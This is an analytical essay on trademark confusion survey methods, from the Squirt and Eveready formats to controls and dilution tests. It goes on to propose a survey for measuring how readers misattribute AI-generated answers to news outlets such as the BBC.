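In 1978 Seven-Up launched a lemonade called Quirst, and the makers of Squirt, a grapefruit drink, sued. The Eighth Circuit's *Squirtco v. Seven-Up Company Usa* (1980) describes two surveys that Squirt's makers commissioned. In Chicago, where Quirst was not yet on sale, interviewers stopped women aged 25 and over leaving department stores and played them four radio advertisements, for Squirt, Quirst, Lysol disinfectant and Kraft cheese. They then asked, "Do you think SQUIRT and QUIRST are put out by the same company or ..." followed by "What makes you think that?" In Phoenix, where shops already sold both drinks, interviewers skipped the advertisements and put the same questions to women who had bought soft drinks that day.

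| City | People interviewed | Same company | Different companies | Didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 152 | 34% | 55% | 11% |
| Phoenix | 476 | 23% | 34% | 43% |

The figure was lower in Phoenix than in Chicago entirely because more people there didn't know. Among people who gave an opinion, 38% in Chicago and 41% in Phoenix said "same company". The table therefore doesn't support Seven-Up's argument that the lower figure showed Quirst gaining its own identity after six weeks in the shops.

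The trial judge counted 61 of the Phoenix women as confused because they had said "same company" and gave a reason that suggested confusion. He also counted 53 who had said "different companies", because their reasons sounded confused to him. That made 114 of 476, or 24% (the court's figure was 25%). Seven-Up called this irrational, and Swann agrees it was a mistake. The appeals judges upheld the verdict anyway, though they wrote that they might well have decided the facts differently.

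Current versions of the format show people both products, sometimes among others, in an imitation of a shop or web page, and ask whether any come from the same or related companies. This suits names that people don't readily recall but do see side by side. However, the question suggests a connection that people may not have thought of themselves. In one case, the judge objected that merely asking whether two advertisements came from the same company created "the impression of a relationship".

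The Squirt format works worst when buyers never see the two products together. In the 1980s U.S. Hosiery sold Workforce socks, mainly at Sears, and Gap sold Workforce jeans in its own shops. A Squirt survey for U.S. Hosiery found that 35% of people thought the two came from one company. Hans Zeisel, working for Gap, measured how many people knew the names and how likely anyone was to come across both, and put the likelihood of confusion below 1%. Each figure suited the side that commissioned it, but Zeisel's is closer to what a trademark case is about, because shoppers can't confuse a product with one they have never heard of.

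### Whom to ask, and how

Researchers should question people who might buy the disputed product. When a company sued over a rival painkiller that looked like its own, it surveyed only users of its own brand, and the court held that the sample should also have included users of other painkillers. A survey about running shoes that questions only people at races has the same fault, because it leaves out ordinary buyers, who probably know the brands less well. Diamond and colleagues consider it less serious to include too many kinds of people than too few, since a researcher can exclude irrelevant answers afterwards but can't add answers from people who weren't asked.

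The questions that decide who qualifies for a survey can also reveal what it is testing. In a dispute between Sunshine and Sun Time orange juice, asking people whether they buy Sunshine would suggest that name to them, while asking which brands of juice they buy would not.

Most trademark surveys now use online panels of volunteers, who don't perfectly represent the public. This matters a lot for a claim that exactly 20% of Americans believe something, but less for a comparison between two randomly assigned groups, because both contain the same kind of volunteer. The comparison would mislead only if the people missing from the panel react differently to the disputed feature.

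A survey should present the product the way consumers encounter it. Squirt's interviewers relied on sound alone, and Seven-Up objected that shoppers choose drinks by sight. But a court accepted a telephone survey about a restaurant called McBagel's, partly because McBagel's advertised on the radio. Experts still disagree about whether to leave the product in view while people answer, because people may simply read the answer off a product in view, or forget one that has been removed. Swann would have left the Ever-Ready lamp in view, since buyers examine a lamp, but would probably have removed the packs of cheap bulbs.

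Small changes in wording can produce large errors. A shampoo advertisement described tests on more than 900 women, each of whom had tried one shampoo. To find out whether viewers understood this, a competitor surveyed them, asking how many "different brands" each woman had tried and offering the answers one, two, three, four, and five or more. Ninety-five percent of those who answered chose two or more. The word "different" and four of the five options had led them towards that answer.

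Agree-or-disagree questions have a similar fault. Diamond and colleagues cite research in which people's habit of agreeing with any statement inflated results by about 10%. That could explain much of the gap between the BBC's figures of 35% and 23% for the share of people who hold news outlets responsible for AI errors. Diamond and colleagues also warn against asking people to predict what they would do in unfamiliar situations, as the BBC did when it asked about losing trust in a news source.

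People who have no opinion will often supply one if a question seems to require it. In Chicago, Squirt's interviewers offered two answers, and 11% of the women volunteered that they didn't know. An explicit "don't know" option commonly raises that share by 20 to 25 percentage points without much change in the ratio between the other answers. An increase of 22 points would have cut Chicago's 34% to about 25%. But the option also lets people who do have a view avoid giving it, so researchers disagree about when to include it. Some instead tell respondents at the start not to guess.

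Open questions, which let people answer in their own words, avoid this kind of prompting, but people mention less in response. In one survey about what children most need to learn, 62% of people chose "to think for themselves" when it was among five suggested answers, but only 5% gave it unprompted. This is one reason Eveready surveys, which rely on recall, tend to give lower confusion figures than Squirt surveys.

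Someone then has to sort the open answers into categories. In a dispute over a Tropicana advertisement, Coca-Cola's expert reported that 43% of respondents thought the juice was fresh-squeezed, but the judge read the same answers and found that no more than 15% did. The best safeguard is to have several people sort the answers independently, without knowing which result the client wants. The other side should also receive the original answers. In another case, the judge criticised an expert for keeping respondents in the results whose explanations were words like "cool" and "LOL".

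For the same reason, neither the interviewers nor the people they question should know who is paying for the survey. Lawyers may help choose relevant questions, but they should take no part in the interviews or the counting.

### Controls and net confusion

Even a well-worded survey will pick up answers unrelated to the disputed feature, because some people guess, some name the market leader whatever they see, and some already hold mistaken beliefs. To measure how common these answers are, researchers randomly assign some people to see the disputed product and others, the control group, to see a version without the disputed feature. Both groups answer the same questions.

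Diamond and colleagues use the example of an imaginary toothpaste called Goldgate. Suppose 35% of people who see it say that the makers of Colgate produce it. Another group sees the same tube with the name Brightfield, and 12% of them say Colgate, perhaps because it is the first toothpaste they think of. Net confusion is 35 minus 12, or 23 percentage points. This is the share of respondents who said Colgate because of the name Goldgate, if the name didn't put anybody off saying Colgate.

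Net confusion has a wider margin of error than the confusion rate for either group alone. With 200 people in each group, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.35 × 0.65/200 + 0.12 × 0.88/200), or about 8 points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 31 points.

The choice of control can matter more than this margin. If the dispute is only about the name, the control should keep everything else, including a red tube that looks like Colgate's. The figures below, also invented, show what happens if it doesn't.

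| What the control group sees | Share who say Colgate | Net confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Same red tube, named Brightfield | 12% | 23 points |
| Plain blue tube, named Brightfield | 4% | 31 points |
| Same red tube, named Goldcate | 31% | 4 points |

The blue tube is a weak control because it leads the researcher to blame the name for confusion that the colour caused, which adds 8 points to the result. Goldcate contains the feature under test, so subtracting the control's result removes most of the confusion. Both mistakes have happened in court. In a 1995 case between two publishers, the judge thought the control product arguably infringed more than the one in dispute.

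A good control changes only the disputed feature, as in a survey about an estate agent's sign. RE/MAX complained that a rival's sign copied its red, white and blue colours, although the sign had the rival's name, Trend Setter Realty, in large letters across it. In the survey, 25.3% of people said that RE/MAX was behind the sign. The figure dropped to 2.7% when the researcher removed the red and blue bars and changed nothing else, so the bars had caused nearly all the confusion.

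In a 2009 case between two makers of protein drinks, 51.9% of the test group seemed confused, but so did 26.5% of the control group. About half of the apparent confusion would have arisen anyway, leaving a net figure of 25.4 percentage points.

Finding a suitable control can be difficult. When a new Canadian football team called itself the Baltimore Colts, the Indianapolis Colts, who had left Baltimore ten years earlier, sued. Their expert used "Baltimore Horses" as a control name. Judge Richard Posner, writing for the Seventh Circuit in 1994, agreed with critics that this "loaded the dice", because Horses is a less attractive name for a team. If fans thought it didn't sound like a professional team, few would have connected it with the NFL, and the survey would have overstated net confusion. Posner suggested Baltimore Leopards instead. Swann replies that few horse-related names were left,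 given the Buffalo Bills and the Birmingham Stallions, but he accepts that the control didn't remove all the irrelevant answers.

Respondents' explanations can't replace a control. They can nearly always give a reason for their answer, but psychologists have found that people often don't know what led them to an opinion. The question "Why do you say that?" is still useful for spotting respondents who weren't paying attention.

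### How much confusion is enough

American courts have no fixed threshold for how much confusion a survey must show. In the Eveready case, the judges noted that the 55% result was far higher than the 11.4%, 18% and 25% that had helped to prove confusion in earlier cases. In the Squirt case, the Eighth Circuit treated about 25% as sufficient and cited another case in which 15% had been enough. In 1983, an appeals court counted a result of 7.6% against a finding of infringement in a dispute between Yogowhip and Miracle Whip salad dressings.

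Lawyers still cite these percentages, but they come mostly from surveys without controls. A gross figure of 15% in the 1970s might have been 5% after subtracting a control group's rate, so a net figure of 15% today is much stronger evidence. The percentages also depend on whom a researcher includes in the total. Seven-Up commissioned a study of what shoppers had actually bought, which found three mistaken shoppers. Seven-Up divided by all 175 buyers of either drink and got 1.7%, while the trial judge divided by the 70 who thought they had bought Squirt and got 4.3%.

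### Measuring dilution and tarnishment

Dilution is harder to measure in a survey than confusion, because dilution law protects famous names even when nobody is confused. Besides tarnishment, the law covers blurring, in which other uses of a famous name make it less distinctive. NYU Stern, New York University's business school, gives the example of a printing shop in Boston called Lexus. Few people would think the car maker had gone into printing, but its lawyers might argue that the shop makes the name slightly less distinctive.

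The simplest survey asks people what the printing shop's name brings to mind. If many say the car, the survey has shown an association. *Testing for Trademark Dilution in Court and the Lab* (Beebe, Germano and colleagues, 2019) reports that most courts still accept this as enough to show dilution. But the Supreme Court has recognised two different links, one from the printing shop to the car and the other from the name Lexus to the car maker and its qualities. The law is concerned with damage to the second link, which the first link doesn't prove, because a person can think of the car whenever she passes the shop and still think only of the car when she hears "Lexus".

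Some experts therefore time how long people take to match the famous brand with its products or qualities after seeing the allegedly diluting use. In earlier studies, people took slightly longer, and supporters of dilution theory interpreted the delay as a sign that the link had weakened.

Beebe and colleagues tested these ideas in experiments, and the results supported the courts that ask for more than association. They also showed that response-time surveys use the wrong control and are invalid. The delay these surveys measure may be real, but they don't establish that it comes from damage to the famous name.

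In a trademark dilution survey, a poorly chosen control can make brief surprise look like lasting damage. Suppose one group sees an advertisement for Lexus printing, another sees one for an unrelated product, and the first group then takes a few hundredths of a second longer to connect Lexus with cars. The delay could come from seeing a familiar word in an unfamiliar place. To show lasting damage, the researcher would need a control group that had a similar surprise without the diluting use, and would need to measure responses some time later. In a commentary on their article, Beebe and colleagues propose replacing the response-time survey with an "association strength test", which could disprove blurring as well as prove it.

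Surveys of tarnishment should be simpler. Researchers can show one group the offensive use and another an inoffensive one, then ask both how much they value the original. In *Testing Tarnishment in Trademark and Copyright Law*, Buccafusco and colleagues (2016) ran two experiments using pornographic versions of well-known works, which lawyers often treat as an obvious case of harm. They found so little support for the theory that they want anyone who alleges tarnishment to have to prove it. Pornography makes this a strong test in one respect, because few associations are more unsavoury. But people know that the original's makers had nothing to do with a pornographic parody, so the result may not apply to shoddy work that people believe the original company produced, where the harm would come through confusion.

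### Objections to trademark surveys

The most obvious complaint about these surveys is that one of the parties pays for them. Posner wrote in the Colts case that many experts will "bend their science" for a generous fee. Swann finds this intemperate, and says that with two exceptions he has found survey experts honourable. He also thinks the Eveready format is so familiar that it is "virtually tamper-proof". Swann isn't neutral, since he commissioned such surveys as a lawyer for clients including Adidas, but he is right that familiarity helps, because a judge who knows the standard questions will notice when an expert changes them.

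Disclosure is a better protection than trust in the experts. The party that offers a survey should hand over its questions, method and answers so that the other side's expert can look for faults. In the Eveready case, the trial court considered the questions before the interviews. The appeals judges commended this and added that parties should try to agree on the questions beforehand.

A company can run a small pilot survey, see that the result hurts its case and decide against a full survey. The court may never learn of the pilot, and lawyers disagree about whether they have to disclose it. The surveys that reach court are therefore probably more favourable to their sponsors than a random selection would be, even if every expert is honest.

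Critics also say that surveys make people pay closer attention than shoppers do. This could make a survey understate confusion, since someone who studies a label may notice a small difference that a hurried shopper would miss. It could also overstate confusion, since people may see a connection because a researcher asks about it. A control group helps with the second problem because both groups answer the same questions, but it can't show whether the product confuses people who barely look at it.

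Seven-Up tried to get around this with a study of shoppers. Its researchers asked people in Phoenix who had used coupons for soft drinks to say, without looking, which brand they had bought. Of the 70 who said Squirt, only three (about 4%) had Quirst. This is much lower than the 23% who thought that one company made both drinks, but the two figures measure different things, since a shopper may know that she has bought Quirst and still believe that the makers of Squirt produce it. Watching what people do reveals mistakes about which product they picked up, but usually not mistakes about who makes it.

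Another objection is that the standard formats treat firm beliefs and faint suspicions alike. In a later set of experiments, Beebe and the same co-authors tested the Eveready and Squirt formats and the Teflon format, which asks whether a word is a brand name or a common name. They found that the usual designs conceal how certain people are of their answers. Certainty matters because people act more readily on firm beliefs. Subtracting the control group's percentage removes some guesses but doesn't show how confident the remaining people are. Researchers could ask people how sure they are, though this would complicate comparison with the percentages from older cases.

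Answers to the questions about approval may reflect mistakes about the law. In 2023 the Supreme Court decided a case about a dog toy that imitated a bottle of Jack Daniel's whiskey. In a concurring opinion, Justice Sonia Sotomayor quoted a survey respondent who was sure that the toy's makers had needed Jack Daniel's permission, and she warned that some people wrongly believe all parodies require permission. Swann replies that a parody has to make clear that it isn't the original, and that this toy failed to do so. But he admits that he doesn't know how to design a control to filter out answers based on that mistake about permission.

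An ordinary control wouldn't remove the answers of people who believe the law requires permission from the net figure, because they will name Jack Daniel's when they see a toy that resembles its bottle but not when they see a plain one. A researcher would have to ask respondents separately whether they think the law requires permission, after they have said who they think gave it.

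## A survey design for measuring misattribution in AI answers

No trademark-style survey of AI answers, or expert report on one, appears to be public. The publishers' lawsuits might produce one, but none seems to have reached the question of what readers believe. The survey design in this section is therefore a proposal, though most of its parts come from methods that courts already accept.

### The closest existing survey

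Beebe, Germano and Steckel (2026), in *Can Disclaimers of Affiliation Dispel Trademark Confusion?*, surveyed 800 Americans about a T-shirt. Participants imagined they were shopping and viewed a web page on their phones where Nostalgia Brands, a company the researchers had invented, was selling a shirt with an old University of Notre Dame logo. The researchers modelled the page on a real dispute over Penn State merchandise. They then asked three questions from the Eveready format: what company or organisation puts out the shirt, whether the shirt is connected with any other company or organisation, and whether any other approved or sponsored it. Anyone who answered yes to either of the last two questions typed in a name.

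In the later of the two experiments, 73% of participants who saw no disclaimer on the page named Notre Dame in at least one answer. Only 22% thought the university put out the shirt, while 56% thought it was connected with the shirt or had approved it. Asking only who made the shirt would have missed most of the confusion. The 73% is a gross figure because every version of the page carried the logo, leaving no control for people who might have named a university on seeing any college shirt.

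An AI answer that cites the BBC is one company's product carrying another organisation's name. The Eveready format suits it better than the Squirt format, which would show the answer beside a BBC page and ask whether both came from the same organisation. Few readers see the two together, because few open the link, and the Squirt question would itself suggest a connection.

Unlike a T-shirt, an AI answer makes statements that may be false and that the outlet may never have published, so the survey's questions and comparison groups have to change.

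### The questions

In the bird-flu example, ChatGPT cited the BBC for a nonexistent order to keep poultry indoors in Shropshire. The question "Who made this statement?" would be ambiguous here, because the hen keeper could correctly say that ChatGPT wrote the sentence and still believe that the BBC had reported the order. Among people who know they are using a chatbot, that mistake is probably more common than thinking the BBC wrote the sentence. The survey therefore needs one question about who wrote the words and another about who had already published the claim.

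| Belief | Question | Mistake it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote it | "Who do you think wrote this sentence?" | Thinking the outlet wrote the AI's words |
| Who reported it | "Do you think anyone had published this claim before it appeared in this answer?" If yes, "Who?" | Thinking the outlet reported something it never reported |
| Who approved it | "Do you think anyone other than the writer approved this sentence before it appeared?" If yes, "Who?" | Thinking the outlet checked or endorsed the answer |
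| Whether it is true | "Do you think this claim is true or false?" | Believing a false claim |

Each question except the last has to allow "don't know", and the last probably should too. "What makes you think so?" follows each one.

None of the questions mentions the BBC, because "Did the BBC approve this?" would suggest an answer that people might not have thought of. They also use "who" and "anyone" instead of "which organisation". Diamond and colleagues point out that asking which "company or store" puts out a shirt tells people that the answer is a company or a store, when they might have been thinking of an individual or a website. With an AI answer, people must feel free to write "a computer" or "nobody". Even "who" suggests a person, so the instructions should state that any kind of answer is fine.

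The T-shirt survey's question about affiliation doesn't work well for AI answers. Some publishers license their articles to AI companies, so a participant who thinks an outlet is connected with ChatGPT may be right. Answers about whether the outlet approved a particular sentence are easier to mark, because a licence to use articles isn't approval of what an AI writes from them. As with the Jack Daniel's dog toy, some people will assume approval because they believe the law requires permission, so the survey should end by asking whether AI companies need permission. This matters in court because, as Beebe and colleagues note, some judges are sceptical of surveys that show only affiliation or sponsorship confusion.

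The survey needs a separate question about whether respondents think the text is true. *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* found that people's beliefs about who wrote AI-written health conversations didn't predict whether they believed them.

The order of the questions could also affect the results. Diamond and colleagues describe a cigarette survey that told people how much tar each product contained before asking which they preferred, and people preferred the one with less tar. Similarly, people who have just typed "BBC" may rate a claim as truer, so half the participants should answer the truth question first. One request for reasons per question is enough, since repeated requests can make people think they haven't yet given the "right" answer.

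Researchers then have to sort the typed answers. In the T-shirt survey, they counted misspellings such as "Nota Dame" and general phrases such as "the school" as references to the university. For AI answers, many people will write something like "ChatGPT, from a BBC article". That correctly names ChatGPT as the writer, but it misattributes the claim if the BBC never published it. Coders should record the named writer and the named source separately, without knowing which version of the answer the participant saw or whether the BBC published the claim.

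### Statements the outlet did and did not make

A survey of misattribution should include both correct and false source labels. Believing that the BBC reported something is a mistake only if the BBC didn't report it. In the Eveready case, the lamp didn't come from the battery company, so everyone who credited that company was wrong. But AI answers often credit outlets correctly, so a survey that showed only correct labels would count accurate readers as confused. Showing only false labels would not separate readers who accept every label from those who can sometimes spot a false one.

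The survey should therefore show both invented and published statements, matched for outlet, subject and length. Some participants would see the invented sentence about Shropshire, and others would see an equally specific sentence about poultry rules that the BBC did publish. If the label raised the share of people who credit the BBC by the same amount for both, readers would be taking labels at face value. If it had less effect on the invented statement, something would be making them doubt it, perhaps its implausibility or the page behind the link. The links should work, and the software should record who opens them.

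A true statement can also be attributed to the wrong outlet. For example, Copilot credited ZDF with a genuine finding by a researcher at Imperial College London. Some test statements should be of this kind, because readers who judge by plausibility may catch a false claim but have no reason to question a true one.

Each participant should read only one answer. After a question about who wrote a sentence, participants will look at the labels in the next answer much more carefully than they would at home.

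### What the comparison groups see

A survey can use several controls to find out which feature causes a response. For an AI answer that names the BBC, four comparisons are useful.

| What the comparison group sees | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|
| The same answer with no source label | Everything the BBC label adds |
| An invented outlet in place of the BBC | What the BBC's own name adds to a label |
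| A plain numbered link | What a visible name adds to a citation |
| The BBC label and a notice that an AI wrote the text | How far the notice reduces false credit |

The main net figure should come from comparison with the version that has no label. Both groups read the same sentence, so the difference between them is the effect of the label as a whole. The researcher has to remove every mention of the outlet, which may appear in a citation, a logo, a link card and the running text. IMS's *Controls in Litigation Surveys*, a guide from a consultancy that runs such surveys, warns that a control that keeps some of the disputed elements will artificially shrink the net result. This would happen if the researcher deleted the BBC's logo but left "according to the BBC" in the text.

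The right number to subtract is the share of people who still say "BBC" when the label names the invented outlet. The share who credit the invented outlet is worth reporting because it shows how readily people credit any name they see. But subtracting it would remove the effect that the survey is testing, as happened with the imaginary Goldcate toothpaste.

A real rival such as Sky News would be a poor substitute for the invented outlet because participants already have opinions about it. In a dispute involving Turtle Wax, a federal appeals court considered a control brand with a well-known owner less appropriate than one whose name didn't suggest a particular company.

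The plain link separates the effect of the outlet's name from the effect of a citation's scholarly look. If the plain link led no more people to credit the BBC than the version without a label, the effect would come from the name. The software should hide the link's address until somebody clicks, because participants could otherwise read the BBC's name in it.

The AI notice condition tests a possible remedy. It keeps the BBC label, so its result can't be the baseline to subtract. In a 2006 false-advertising case, a court found a disclaimer an inadequate substitute for a control group.

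The T-shirt experiments suggest that the wording of a notice matters. Fine print stating that Nostalgia Brands was not affiliated with or sponsored by Notre Dame cut confusion from 73% to 28%. When participants also had to tick a box to confirm they had read a fuller statement, confusion fell to 9%. With a bold, highlighted notice reading "NOTRE DAME LOGO USED WITHOUT PERMISSION", confusion was 36%. The difference between the bold notice and the fine print could be due to chance, but Beebe and colleagues suspect that the bold notice did less because it didn't explain how the two organisations were related. A label that just says "AI-generated" doesn't explain this either. The survey could compare it with a sentence such as "ChatGPT wrote this answer and the BBC has not checked it".

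People may also miss the notice. Beebe and colleagues describe a study from the 1980s in which 600 doctors and pharmacists read a drug company's brochure. For some, a footnote stated that the company was not connected with another firm called Schering. For others, the footnote omitted the word "not", and a third group saw no footnote. The groups' answers didn't differ significantly, probably because many people never noticed the footnote, which was on the third of twelve pages.

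The notice could also change how true people think the claim is. Wang and colleagues found that a sentence naming ChatGPT as the author lowered an article's perceived accuracy. An experiment reviewed in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust* found that listing the sources used for an AI-written article reduced the loss of trust. To separate these effects, the survey would need to show the notice both with and without the BBC label, which adds another group.

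A made-up answer option can measure guessing without an extra group of respondents. In IMS's example, 25% of respondents choose a real reason for buying a product and 4% choose a made-up one, "the product comes in a cardboard box". Subtracting the guesses leaves 21 points. A survey on AI answers could end with a list of organisations that might have approved the answer, including one that doesn't appear in the answer. The list has to come last because it suggests names, so it can only supplement the open questions.

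The researchers should announce beforehand which control they will use for the headline figure. Otherwise a publisher could choose the control that gives the largest net result, and an AI company could choose the one that gives the smallest.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose 300 people see answers that credit the BBC with statements it never made, and another 300 see the same answers with no label. In the labelled group, 126 people (42%) say the BBC wrote the sentence or had published the claim. In the unlabelled group, 45 people (15%) say so, perhaps because the BBC is the first news organisation they think of. Net confusion is 42 minus 15, or 27 percentage points.

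The formula used for the Goldgate toothpaste gives a margin of error of about 7 points, so the 95% interval is about 20 to 34 points. According to Beebe and colleagues, American courts generally look for confusion among at least 20% to 30% of the relevant public, so a result of 27 points could matter in a lawsuit. That range doesn't measure how much harm the false credits do.

Another 600 people see answers that credit the BBC with statements it did make, again with or without the label.

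| Statement | Credit the BBC, with label | Credit the BBC, no label | Effect of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The BBC never made it | 42% | 15% | 27 points of false credit |
| The BBC made it | 46% | 14% | 32 points of correct credit |

The label has almost as much effect when it is wrong as when it is right. The 5-point gap has a margin of error of about 10 points, so this sample of 1,200 people provides no good evidence that readers can tell correct labels from incorrect ones.

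Researchers can then combine the survey result with an audit of AI answers. Suppose an assistant names the BBC in 1,000,000 answers a month, and 5% of them (50,000) credit it with a statement it never made. If each of those answers has one reader and the label misleads 27% of these readers, about 13,500 people wrongly credit the BBC because of the label. Another 15%, or 7,500, would have done so without the label.

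Sampling error in the survey alone gives a range of roughly 10,000 to 17,000 people. But the 5% is also an estimate. If it came from an audit of 400 answers, it would have a margin of about 2 points either way, and allowing for both sources of error would widen the range to roughly 7,000 to 20,000. The audit would need about 1,100 answers to match the survey's relative precision, so a bigger survey with the same audit would do little to narrow the range.

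The estimate depends on several assumptions that are hard to check. The calculation assumes that each answer has one reader and that nobody reads two, so it counts readings rather than people. It also assumes that readers at home pay as much attention to the sentence and its label as survey participants do, which probably makes the estimate too high. The 5% has to come from the same assistant and period, with the same definition of a false credit. Researchers can't use the EBU's 15% or the 30.6% from Seo and colleagues, because both include errors other than crediting an outlet with a statement it never made.

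Some of the 13,500 readers may not have believed the claim. If 70% of them answered the truth question by saying it was true, about 9,450 would have been wrong about both the BBC and the facts. The other 4,050 would have thought that the BBC had published something untrue, which is worse for the BBC.

If the other 950,000 answers credit the BBC correctly, the 32-point effect means that the label also helps about 304,000 readers identify the source. An AI company could fairly cite that benefit, but it doesn't correct the false credits in other answers.

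### Harm to the outlet

The 13,500 readers may not have thought any less of the BBC. To measure harm to an outlet, a separate experiment would have to vary whether the answer names the outlet and whether the claim is true. In the false versions, the outlet never made the claim. Participants would then rate their trust in several outlets, including the one under test. The figures below, which are also invented, are average trust ratings of the BBC on a scale from 0 to 100.

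| | True claim | False claim |
|---|---|---|
| BBC named | 62 | 57 |
| BBC not named | 60 | 60 |

Naming the BBC beside a true claim raises trust by 2 points, and naming it beside a false one lowers trust by 3, so the label's effect is 5 points worse when the claim is false. The bottom row is needed because a false claim might lower trust in every outlet, named or not, and the BBC shouldn't count that loss as damage from the label.

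An effect like this may not appear straight away, because most readers of a false claim won't know it is false and so have no reason to trust the BBC less. The experiment should measure trust after reading, after a correction, and about two weeks later. The harm could shrink over those two weeks as people forget the answer, or grow if they remember the claim and the BBC but forget that a chatbot was involved.

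The correction needs careful wording because "ChatGPT made this up and the BBC never reported it" tells people whom to blame. The hen keeper would more likely learn about the mistake by ringing the council, which would tell her that there was no order but not how the error arose. Some participants should therefore learn only that the claim was false, and others should get the full explanation. The difference between the two groups would show how much of the blame falls on the BBC because readers don't know where the error came from. Participants who read a true claim should learn that it was true, so that everyone gets a message about accuracy. The survey would then record reactions to an actual error, whereas the BBC's 42% figure comes from a hypothetical question.

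Trust ratings alone could fail to show the damage from an error like Gemini's false claim about SVT and Viktor Orbán, so participants should also say where they place the outlet politically.

The survey should also include a task that measures behavior. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, showed 2,870 British adults the same article with either a news agency photograph or a matching AI-generated image, and measured demand for the outlet's newsletter. On average, the type of image made little difference to demand. But among people who thought the image was AI-generated, demand was about 10 percentage points lower, and they rated the outlet's quality lower by a similar amount, even when the photograph was real. Many misremembered where the image came from.

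The finding suggests that outlets can lose readers over mistakes they didn't make. But the researchers assigned which images people saw, not what they believed about them, and people who already disliked the outlet may have been more likely to suspect a fake. The experiment on AI answers would have the same problem if it compared people who blamed the BBC with people who didn't, so its main analysis should compare the randomly assigned groups.

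A survey needs many people to detect a small loss of trust, such as the fall of 0.1 standard deviations in trust in news in the Süddeutsche Zeitung experiment. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small in the four-way comparison, it would need about 3,100 people in each of the four groups, or about 12,500 in total. It would need about half as many if participants had rated their trust in many outlets a week earlier and those ratings had a correlation of 0.7 with the later ones. Without earlier ratings, detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations would take about 800 people per group.

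### Choosing which answers to test

The survey should test a random sample of the false credits that an audit finds in real answers, so that its net figure and the audit's error rate describe the same set of errors. If researchers wrote the test answers themselves, the result would depend on how convincing their inventions were. Examples from the lawsuits would be no better, because publishers present the ones that help their case.

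AI systems often cite different sources when asked the same question again. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, Sielinski (2026) put the same 200 questions on each of three topics (bird feeders, running gear and multivitamins) to Gemini, Perplexity and OpenAI's SearchGPT every day for nine days. For pairs of answers to the same question, the study divided the number of websites that both cited by the number that either cited. The median was about 50% for Perplexity and 30% for Gemini. At most one pair of Gemini answers in a thousand cited exactly the same sites. Most of the cited pages hadn't changed between answers, so the variation came mainly from the AI systems.

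A single-day audit can therefore mislead. National Geographic received about 3% of Gemini's citations about bird feeders on the first day and almost none on the other eight. To estimate the share of answers that cite a particular site to within a 15-point interval, the study needed 60 to 80 questions for SearchGPT and 140 to 150 for Gemini. Sielinski recommends fixing the number of questions in advance, because an interval that looks narrow enough can widen again as more answers are collected. News questions may need more, since the news also changes.

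Answers also vary between users. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, tested how an AI's stored notes about a user affect the sources it cites. Six models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered five questions about the American midterm elections, and each question always came with the same ten search results. Some runs included one sentence of memory. Each combination of model, question and memory ran ten times, producing 3,000 answers.

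A note that the user "likes to read" a certain publisher made that publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to appear among the first three citations. Citations of an article containing misinformation or conspiracy claims rose by 6.3 points with a note that the user distrusted mainstream media and was developing a theory about the integrity of the election. A note about a houseplant made no detectable difference.

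If commercial assistants behave in the same way, people who like an outlet will see its name more often than others do, including when it is credited falsely. Researchers should therefore recruit people who use the assistant instead of surveying the general public, ask which outlets they read, and give more weight to those most likely to see the label. They should also collect answers through accounts with different histories. Hagar's method of keeping the search results the same would let them find out whether a false credit came from the pages or from the user's profile, but it runs the models in an open-source system, not inside ChatGPT or Claude.

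People often ask about the news with a mistaken idea already in mind, so a realistic set of questions would include some with false premises, in about the proportion that people ask them. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) embeds subtle falsehoods in questions about recent events to test whether assistants check the falsehoods or build an answer around them.

Researchers then have to decide how many answers to show. In the worked example, all 300 people in a group could read the same answer, or 15 people could read each of 20 answers. Using one answer would give a precise result, but only for that answer. Suppose the label's effect varies between answers with a standard deviation of 10 points. The margin of error on net confusion would then be about 8 points with 20 answers and 13 with three, compared with 7 if the effect did not vary.

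At an error rate of 5%, finding 20 false credits means checking about 400 answers that name the outlet. That is too many for journalists to check alone, so a language model could check them first, with journalists confirming the errors it flags and checking a random sample of the rest.

### Attention and little-known outlets

Beebe and colleagues hid an attention check in a question about T-shirt sizes, whose text told readers to choose "Other" and type a four-digit number. In the two experiments, 88% and 84% of participants passed, and the results hardly changed when the analysis included those who failed.

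An AI survey could use a similar check, but it shouldn't exclude people who fail to notice the source label. It's normal to overlook labels, so an estimate of how many readers an assistant misleads has to include people who do. Excluding them would also bias the comparison with the control group, which has no label to miss, so researchers couldn't exclude the same kind of people from it. Researchers should ask participants at the end which outlet the answer named and report the results, but keep everyone in the main analysis.

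The survey should use the layout that people see in practice. The T-shirt survey required participants to use a phone so that everyone would see roughly the same page. A survey of Google's summaries on phones would have to hide the sources wherever Google does, or it would test a layout that Google's users don't see.

In an ordinary Eveready survey, few people name an obscure brand, but the label on an AI answer supplies the name, so even an obscure outlet can score highly. Some participants will only be copying the name from the screen, as some people may have repeated "Ever-Ready" from the lamp. Asking participants for their reasons would help identify the copiers, and half the participants could answer with the AI's text out of view to show how much copying affects the results.

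Few people would guess an obscure name without a prompt, which makes net figures hard to compare. Suppose 36% credit a local newspaper when the label names it and nobody does when the label is missing. Its net figure is 36 points, higher than the BBC's 27, although fewer people credited it. The label would have caused all of the paper's false credits but only some of the BBC's. A survey about a local paper should also question people in its area. Those who have never heard of the paper can still credit it with a false claim, which may be the first thing they learn about it, but they have no existing trust in it to lose.

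### Showing people false statements

The survey has to show hundreds of people false statements under the name of an organisation that didn't make them, which in effect repeats the harm it is meant to measure.

Researchers already run studies that involve deception by AI. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), an assistant tried to persuade participants to choose a particular answer and was allowed to lie. According to the assistant's instructions, each participant had signed a waiver acknowledging possible deception and would get a full explanation of the correct answer afterwards.

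The same safeguards suit a survey of AI answers, but people who have just read that they may be deceived will be more suspicious than ordinary readers. Since every group reads the same consent form, the comparison between groups is still fair, but the percentages may be lower than in everyday use. A milder warning, that some of the information may be inaccurate, would be honest and closer to the notices assistants already display.

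The two-week delay in the test of harm to the outlet is harder to justify. Everyone who read a false claim would already know it was false, but some participants wouldn't know where the error came from and might keep blaming the outlet unfairly until the experiment ended.

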